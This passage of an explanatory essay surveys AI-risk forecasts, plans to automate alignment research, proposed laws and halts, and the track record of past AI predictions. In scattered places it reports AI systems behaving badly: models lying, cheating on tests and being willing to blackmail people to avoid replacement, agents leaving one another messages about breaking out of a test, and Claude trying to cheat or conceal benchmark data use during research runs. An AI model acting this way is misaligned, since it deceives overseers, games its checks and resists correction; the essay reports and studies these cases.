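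Optimists also say that developers get many attempts. Garriga-Alonso argues that because progress is smooth and new models are expensive, no single model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone, so people can learn from each failure. Yudkowsky still fears that the first serious mistake will leave no chance for another attempt.

The third reason is that tests show alignment improving. Leike, who led Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was nervous in early 2025, when models trained heavily by trial and error lied, cheated on tests and were willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Anthropic then had one AI place a model in tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown, while another AI judged its behaviour. On this measure, the models of November 2025 were much better aligned than those of May. Modest extra training reduced one kind of misbehaviour to "essentially 0".

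The events of summer 2026 damaged the third argument most. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's, so a good score evidently did not mean what Leike had hoped. In March, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Barak, 2026) had called the lack of significant scheming or collusion between models perhaps the most important good news, because it meant that AI could monitor AI. Four months later, OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages about how to break out of a test. The argument from many attempts has held up better. The July failures were survivable, and Pachocki said that OpenAI's next public model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

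But all of this evidence comes from models that people can still more or less understand. Leike calls this alignment on "easy mode", because people can read what a model did and see that it was wrong. Once its work is beyond them, they would be improving a score they can neither inspect nor fully trust. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that methods for overseeing stronger models had worked better than he expected, but he also thinks much of this breaks down when models are far beyond human ability. The optimists may be right that people will soon be able to control today's AI. But in Russell's comparison, *S* has to be the time until people can control AI much more capable than they are, and nobody has been able to test a method on such AI.

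### The plan to have AI do the safety work

Leike argues that people only have to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align superintelligence themselves. Human experts can still check the work of such a system because it is about as capable as they are. He argues that if people are able to work out how to align superintelligence, an automated researcher of human ability can too. Under the companies' plan, each generation of AI would then help align the next. Pachocki lists building an automated AI researcher, and working with it on alignment, as part of OpenAI's first priority.

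There is some evidence that AI can do this kind of work. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, the task was to find a way for a weak model to teach a stronger one, as people might one day have to supervise an AI cleverer than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000. However, The Decoder reports that the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the method on a production model.

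In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a broader test, giving Claude ten known failures to fix in small models, including deception, flattery and cheating for reward. Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again, often more than 150 times. It closed between 26% (flattery) and 96% (cheating) of the gap to a perfect score. The fixes also worked on tests Claude had never seen and on somewhat larger models. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, against 20% for methods proposed by experienced human researchers. The comparison is unequal because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. But Claude cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

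The choice of problems matters more than the size of the gains. Chen and colleagues picked failures that a benchmark can measure and left out harder ones, such as supervising a model whose work people can't judge. They did not test whether the fixes survive heavy further training on other tasks, which Pachocki says tends to wear away good behaviour. In 2.4% of the runs, a monitor caught Claude trying to cheat, for example by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, or by concealing that it had used data from the benchmark. That rate is low, but Claude was doing the research, and people would be relying on it for honest results.

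An example with invented numbers shows why the unmeasurable part matters so much. Suppose that half of an eight-year alignment problem can be scored automatically, and that AI does that half at once, leaving four years of work. If AI also cuts the time to danger from two years to one, the chance that danger comes first is 4 ÷ (1 + 4), or 80%. Without AI's effects, it was 8 ÷ (2 + 8), which is also 80%.

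Cotra thinks the plan is better than it sounds. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she says people have often used a technology to handle the problems it created. Cars helped criminals get away, but the police got cars too, and computers made hacking possible but also help detect it. She would use early AI labour for alignment and for other work, such as defending against cyberattacks and pandemics and helping people reach political agreements. At each level of capability, people and AI would do the work needed to make the next level safe. She is fairly optimistic about this in principle.

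Her doubts concern four things that the plan takes for granted:

1. **AI gets good at safety research in time.** It might become excellent at making AI more capable, where results are easy to score, while remaining poor at nearly everything else.
2. **The AI wants to help.** A misaligned system would have a reason to sabotage alignment research, and any other work that made a takeover harder.
3. **Companies redirect the labour.** They say they will, but when she spoke none had promised any particular share, and a rival that kept its AI on capabilities would pull ahead.
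4. **There is enough time.** She would want much longer than the 12 months or so that she thought might be available.

The second assumption makes the plan sound circular. Leike's reply is that people can check the work, which is a good answer to simple kinds of deliberate sabotage. A reader of his essay raised a harder objection that applies even without sabotage. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, but thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes in small judgements throughout every experiment, and copies of that model would be doing much of the checking. Using models from rival companies would help somewhat, though they learn from similar data by similar methods.

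Barak doubts the plan because he thinks alignment needs many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea, so AI will help but won't solve the problem outright. Meanwhile, companies will keep giving AI more important work, including capabilities research.

When Cotra gave the interview in October 2025, she expected that in the early 2030s AI would outdo the best human experts at any remote computer task. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* reports that by March 2026 she was writing that she had underestimated AI again. After METR's November findings, it is quite possible that the period in which the plan has to work has already begun. The third assumption is the easiest to test now, because a company could publish the share of its computing power and AI labour that goes to safety. METR had planned a check of roughly this, but Anthropic dropped it.

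### How fast can institutions move?

Laws can also change the comparison, but they take time to pass and more time to take effect. In June Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, still offered an "early outline" of a possible law. The main American state measures that Cotra had found promising, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, deal with transparency and whistleblower protection rather than the pace of development.

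If Congress passed a law six months from now and its main duties began a year later, they would apply from about June 2028. That is nine months after the end of the period in which Amodei feared that a swarm might be able to take over the internet, and more than halfway through Christiano's three years. If the median time to uncontrollable AI were two years, there would be a 41% chance that it had arrived before the law applied. A median of ten years would lower that chance to 10%, and the law would then come reasonably in time.

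Companies can act faster. Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and by late November they had started. On 30 November he announced, in a post reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The company also bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on its successors for 14 days, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. With a 90-day wait, AI could build a better AI and put it to work on the next one only about four times a year, however fast the research became.

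Companies can quickly drop voluntary safeguards, even if they were also quick to adopt them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, in some cases because competitors might not do the same. A law would be harder to abandon, but the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei's plan depends on regulators being trustworthy and does nothing to ensure that they are.

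### Undoing the crossing

People can still reverse threshold 3 after crossing it if they can slow AI down. How far they get depends on how long the delay lasts, which depends on who takes part. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The paper proposes a worldwide halt that could last for decades, and concedes that the political will for it doesn't exist.

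Applied to the first case in the model, where the medians are two and eight years, these delays have very different effects:

| Halt | Length | Chance that danger comes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% |
| Every company matches Anthropic's training delay | 6 weeks | 79% |
| United States only | 6 months | 77% |
| United States and China, without worldwide enforcement | 2 years | 67% |
| Worldwide and enforced | 20 years (as an example) | 14% |

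In the table, safety research is assumed to continue at its usual pace during each halt, which may be too optimistic for the longest one. Researchers would eventually run out of things to learn from existing models, and Pachocki notes that progress on alignment has usually come alongside general progress in AI. Barak is not confident that governments would use the time wisely.

A halt alone would have to last about five and a half years to lower the 80% chance to 50%. Without a halt, safety research would have to go four times as fast. But a two-year halt combined with safety research going twice as fast from the start would lower the chance to 47%.

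## What dates and probabilities do forecasters give?

Most forecasters give a date for a milestone in AI's abilities, such as a superhuman AI researcher, and a separate probability of disaster. Few give a date for loss of control. As of late 2026, the leading dates range from early 2027 to 2050, and the probabilities from less than 0.1% to 62%. Much of this spread comes from forecasters answering different questions, but some of it is real disagreement.

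### How forecasters arrive at a number

The simplest method is to extend a trend. This requires a starting point, a growth rate and an endpoint, and modest changes in these assumptions can move the date by years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best model in April 2026 could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. Suppose that AI can replace a company's programmers once this length reaches three years of work, or about 6,000 hours. That would require 12 doublings, which would take five and a half years at 5.5 months each. If the endpoint were one year of work and the length doubled every four months, it would take three and a half years.

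*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why Kokotajlo moved from the slower pair of assumptions to the faster pair in early 2026. He changed the growth rate because of new measurements, and the finishing line because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The second reason is much harder for anyone else to check.

A forecaster also has to choose the shape of the curve. Epoch AI compared several shapes by testing how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. On the three measures that showed acceleration, two separate straight lines did best, which looks more like a single change of pace than a rate that keeps rising.

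Other forecasters model the feedback loop directly. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Project's model. One crucial input is how far AI must advance before it can take over all of a company's coding. The group first estimated this from time horizons, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon is long enough, or whether any would be.

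They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they track the excess over 1 and estimate how fast it doubles. If programmers now work twice as fast as they would without AI, and the excess doubles every six months, the uplift will be 3 in six months, 5 in a year and 9 in 18 months. They extend this trend until the uplift reaches the level expected of an AI that needs no human programmers.

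More detailed models rely on more assumptions that could be wrong. In February 2026, METR published a simpler model by Kwa, with eight parameters, which predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research by around 2032.

The remaining methods rely on people's judgement. Surveys ask experts, while forecasting platforms and tournaments pool the answers of many forecasters, often including superforecasters, whose past predictions were unusually accurate. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, note that experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Pooling cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not mistakes that everyone shares. Surveys are also slow, so their results can be out of date when the evidence changes every month.

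### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

The AI Futures Project sharply revised its forecast dates five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they rushed it out because the matter was urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

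They start from METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this they infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's more precise figure for the acceleration, thezvi reports, was about 1.9. The extra pace is then 0.9, and counting 80% of it gives

*1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7*

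The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters more than the rounding. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 or 3, and the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.6 for those values.

Less than three months earlier, the group had published forecasts from its model. The most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. By METR's figures, the acceleration is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*.

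When something this improbable seems to have happened, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. If we start from the model's 4% and assume that METR would be five times as likely to report such a speed-up if it were real as if it were not, the probability that it is real rises only to about 17%. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model had been wrong, which is reasonable because METR had examined the company's data and the model had only predicted them. But they have not established what was wrong with the model, and they call their analysis highly preliminary.

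They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing what to investigate keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
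| Uplift per benchmark point | Each further point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up research by a growing factor | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Better software alone can sustain a runaway | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The first four methods do not account for AI further speeding up its own development, so their dates could be too late. The labour uplift date could also be too early, because staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. Uplift per benchmark point gives December if the staff's estimates are accurate, and July if AI was barely speeding up research 12 months ago and the whole gain has come since.

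In the filtering method, the group runs the model under many different assumptions and keeps only the runs in which AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In half of the remaining runs, the superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. This is earlier than the research taste method suggests, partly because the model lets each advance speed up the next. The remaining runs also usually have AI that was already better at choosing research directions. In the median case, it matched a median human researcher by September 2026.

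The February date deserves less weight than the others. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than four runs in 100 reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November, so the filtered forecast relies on the extreme runs of a model that has just proved inaccurate. The result also depends heavily on which runs the group keeps. If the group keeps only runs that also have a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast date moves later, because progress in those runs is accelerating less steeply.

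The methods are also not independent, because nearly all of them use information about Anthropic and two can use the same estimates by its staff. If those estimates are too high, several forecasts will be too early.

After weighing these results and other evidence, all the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. For that to happen, AI would have to gain this broader ability when it takes over AI research or within months afterward. They expect this because an AI that can do all the research can also work on its own remaining weaknesses.

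Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasters are calling for one, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that slowdown happens and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, their forecast will not have been wrong.

Writing on thezvi, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He thinks humanity could realistically lose control or pass the point of no return that year, though he considers this unlikely.

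Mowshowitz also thinks METR's report should not have surprised so many people. OpenAI and Anthropic had already said that their work was speeding up, and about six weeks before the report Anthropic had estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5. Anyone who trusted those statements had less reason to change their forecast in November.

His figure is somewhat easier to defend than the group's. Several of the simple methods give dates close to the end of 2027, so a delay of a few months would push the milestone into 2028. The earliest date comes from the filtered model, which relies on METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

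### Other current forecasts

Sentinel, another forecasting group, now expects superhuman AI in about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. That is close to Mowshowitz's forecast.

Google DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg also give early dates, but for different milestones. The Free Press Journal's *‘It's Soon’* (2026) reports that Hassabis, who runs the company, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he proposes is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. Legg gives a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives ‘Minimal AGI’ before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He defines this roughly as AI that can do the mental tasks a typical person can. Few people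 could have discovered general relativity, so Legg's milestone could be reached years before Hassabis's and both forecasts could still be right.

Definitions vary as much in other forecasts. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, has a long-running question on general AI that also requires the system to be able to assemble a complicated model car. The forecast date therefore depends on progress in robotics, which most of the other forecasts leave out. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027". In the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) points out that the report does not define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could score the prediction a year later.

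The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, reports by far the latest of these dates. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

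The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Including it lowers the chance of agreement by 2050 from 50% to about 40%, and the chance by 2039 from 25% to about 20%. These figures are rough because they combine the median answers to separate questions.

Different definitions explain little of the gap between the panel's forecasts and the AI Futures Project's. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone about as hard as the panel's AGI, apart from the conditions on cost and commercial availability. The timing of the survey explains more, because the panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, before AI solved so many mathematical problems and before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

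In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The panel would probably give an earlier date for AGI today, though it is hard to say how much earlier.

The panel's other answers suggest that its members' expectations are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view than to *AI 2027*. The experts thought AI's impact by 2040 was most likely to resemble that of electricity, with a 35% chance. They gave a 24% chance to an impact on the scale of agriculture and an 11% chance to one like the rise of humans.

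The philosopher Toby Ord argues for broad timelines, which spread the probability over many years instead of concentrating it around one date. The November update is a good reason to do so. A forecaster's boldest assumptions gave less than a 4% chance to something that apparently happened within three months, so the range was probably too narrow. The next surprise could come in either direction. A broad forecast can include a serious chance for 2027 and still leave plenty of probability for the 2030s and beyond.

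### The Delphi study

Forecasts of AI's abilities do not cover how much harm it will do. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the specialists, 214 completed all three rounds. They rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

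For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody adds new protections against AI risks, and again for one in which companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy.

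Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and the ability to develop weapons, had the highest average at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. The average for misaligned AI was about 17%. With pragmatic efforts, only five risks remained above 10%, but none fell below 5%.

The 18 figures cannot be added up. Eighteen risks at 10% each would come to 180%, which is impossible. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

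*1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%*

The 18 risks are not independent. If AI helps someone make a biological weapon, the same disaster may count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If every catastrophe fell under all 18 risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be only 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and expect the outcomes to be correlated. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) says that nobody should combine the probabilities into one figure.

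A single probability can cover catastrophes of very different severity. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes the result as at least a 10% chance of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. US government agencies typically value a statistical life at around $10 million, so a million deaths would count as about $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. The financial loss alone would be enough, though readers may remember only the deaths. The attack Amodei described, with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, would therefore qualify even if nobody died.

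Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists who volunteered for their survey on AI risk may have been more concerned than other experts, and that they were not trained forecasters.

Another survey supports this suspicion. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050 and a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Together these imply about a 15% chance by 2031, which is lower than the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities alone, even though 50 deaths would be enough to count. The comparison is only approximate, because the Delphi definition includes damage to rights and democracy, and some of its risks, such as inequality, could do their harm gradually.

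### Comparing the probabilities

A probability means little without its event, its period and its condition. Periods are the easiest to adjust for. If the chance of an event over *n* years is *p*, and the risk is the same each year, the annual chance is

*1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)*

Hubinger's 10% over ten years then comes to about 1% a year. In December 2024, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton estimated a 10–20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026). That is only 0.4–0.7% a year, although his overall figure is at least as high as Hubinger's.

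These annual averages can mislead, because few forecasters think the risk is spread evenly across years. In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. That would imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years if the first passed safely.

The conditions attached to a forecast can matter just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 1% chance of this by 2050 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Weighting the two scenarios equally, and ignoring anything in between, gives 3%. For the period up to 2030, the forecasts were 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

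Christiano's one-in-three figure is also conditional. According to Head Topics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026), it is the chance that, if development continues at its current pace, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year. The figure therefore includes cases in which the AI never uses that power.

| Event | Date or period | Condition | Probability | Source |
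|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely | Lifland and colleagues |
| Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027 | None stated | Under 50%, but not far under | Mowshowitz |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% | Lifland and colleagues |
| Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | None reported | 65% (provisional) | Legg |
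| AGI, with a limit on cost | By 2050 | The panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | 50% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI able to overthrow a government | Within a year of November 2026 | Current pace continues | About one in three | Christiano, in Head Topics |
| AI takeover | None stated | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About one in two | Christiano |
| Catastrophic loss of control | Within three years of September 2026 | None reported | 15% | Christiano, in La Nouvelle Tribune |
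| Human extinction caused by AI | Within ten years of September 2026 | None stated | Above 10% | Hubinger |
| Human extinction caused by AI | Within thirty years of December 2024 | None reported | 10–20% | Hinton, in La Nouvelle Tribune |
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2050 | Slow progress up to 2030 | 1% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2050 | Rapid progress up to 2030 | 5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
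| AI event killing 50 people or costing $100 billion | By 2050 | None | 62% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | 2025–2030 | Business as usual | 21.5% | Saeri and colleagues |
| Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | 2025–2030 | Pragmatic efforts to reduce risk | 12% | Saeri and colleagues |

Some rows conflict even after we allow for different definitions. Any one forecaster should think human extinction less likely than the death of a tenth of the population, because extinction is a far worse event. But Hubinger gives extinction more than a 10% chance within ten years, while the panel's median expert gives the smaller catastrophe only a 5% chance by 2050, even with rapid progress. Faster progress alone cannot explain the difference. The panel answered before the July incidents and the faster pace of the autumn, but its 5% already assumes that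 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Hubinger and the panel disagree about what such AI would do and whether people could stop it.

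## How accurate have past warnings and past doubts been?

When forecasters disagree, it makes sense to check how accurate their earlier forecasts were. Both sides of the AI dispute have made predictions about AI's abilities that we can now check, and most of them underestimated progress over the past few years. Predictions of catastrophe are much harder to check because the predicted event has not happened yet, and if it did, few people would survive to evaluate them.

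### The AI Futures Project's dates

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over all coding and then becoming superintelligent, both in 2027. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, already thought at the time that this would probably take longer. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the dates by which he and Lifland thought there was a 50% chance of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 row applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues announced that month.

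| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The longer timeline made the news when the group published a new model at the end of December 2025. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that a "doom timeline" had slipped, and compared the scenario's 2027 with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. The group objected that the two dates were different kinds of figure, since 2027 was the single year it had considered most likely and 2034 was the new model's result using Lifland's middle estimates.

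A forecaster's most likely year for a milestone can be well before their median. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030. Still, the medians moved by about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland, which is a lot for nine months.

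In April 2026 the group changed direction and moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited new measurements and the sudden popularity of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's forecast was November 2027, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's was January 2030, with a range extending to 2070.

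The November update was the sharpest. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all expected one in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

### Honest updating or unreliable methods?

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, but the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable, because a foreseeable revision should already have been made. Lifland's median forecast moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If earlier and later revisions had been equally likely each time, the chance of that would have been one in 32. He says he used to discount short timelines because he thought they were over-represented among people drawn to AI safety. That was a sensible precaution, but he discounted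 them too much and took years to correct it.

Every median forecast Kokotajlo gave from November 2020 to April 2026 fell between 2027 and 2030, a steadier record than the headlines suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader could mistake his 2021 story about the years up to 2026 for a slightly garbled history of what happened.

The forecasting methods have done worse than the forecasters. The pseudonymous critic titotal attacked the calculations behind the scenario in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, and Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms and promised changes. In July 2025 he moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. The group also admitted that a graph it had shared on social media did not represent the model's typical output. Its replacement model then did not predict the speed-up that METR's findings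 implied in November.

Even a model without mistakes would swing a good deal. In August Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers once the factor reached 20. The wait is then

*5 months × log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months*

which gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of 3.6 months, and that would bring the date forward to November 2027. Both inputs are defensible.

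The group's updating looks honest to methodical outsiders, who can see each revision and the reasons for it. But its methods cannot reliably distinguish one year from the next, so its range deserves more weight than its headline year.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI 2027 scenario made enough concrete predictions for others to check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and in August the group put it at 70–90%.

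They were grading their own work, but they did not choose the most flattering method. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% in February. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought mattered less than the rest. The AI Futures Project lists misses in both directions:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%.
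- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- The scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals. The group now thinks the real lead was two months at most.
- AI helped a good deal with coding, as predicted, but less with the rest of AI research.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, its jump to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But the acceleration due to AI, which was behind the scenario in February, was ahead of it by November.

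### What the forecasting tournament got wrong

The largest independent check comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. It asked 169 superforecasters and specialists 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. Four concerned AI tests, and this is how likely each group had thought the results that occurred:

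| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (broad knowledge exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups predicted slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were wrong by much more. The four errors are related, because all four results followed from language models improving faster than people expected. Anyone who didn't foresee that was likely to get all four wrong.

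The specialists may also have been more accurate on AI because they were optimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and specialists $3.50, so the specialists were less accurate here. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters did better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

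More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one such problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% that September.

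Company leaders were the main exception. Todd found them slightly too optimistic, and says that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. If Amodei's warning about a swarm is off by the same factor, his six to 12 months would become six to 36, or March 2027 to September 2029. This pattern comes from forecasts of AI progress in general, so it is only a rough guide to when AI might gain an ability as specific as taking over the internet.

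Forecasters have sometimes overestimated progress on particular tests too. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI analysed with two other groups, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual score was 81%. Many older AI forecasts also predicted progress far too early. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but radiologists are still at work ten years later. Todd's 18 months fell in an unusually fast period, and a forecaster who learns to expect more than the experts do will be wrong when progress slows.

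### Cotra's errors

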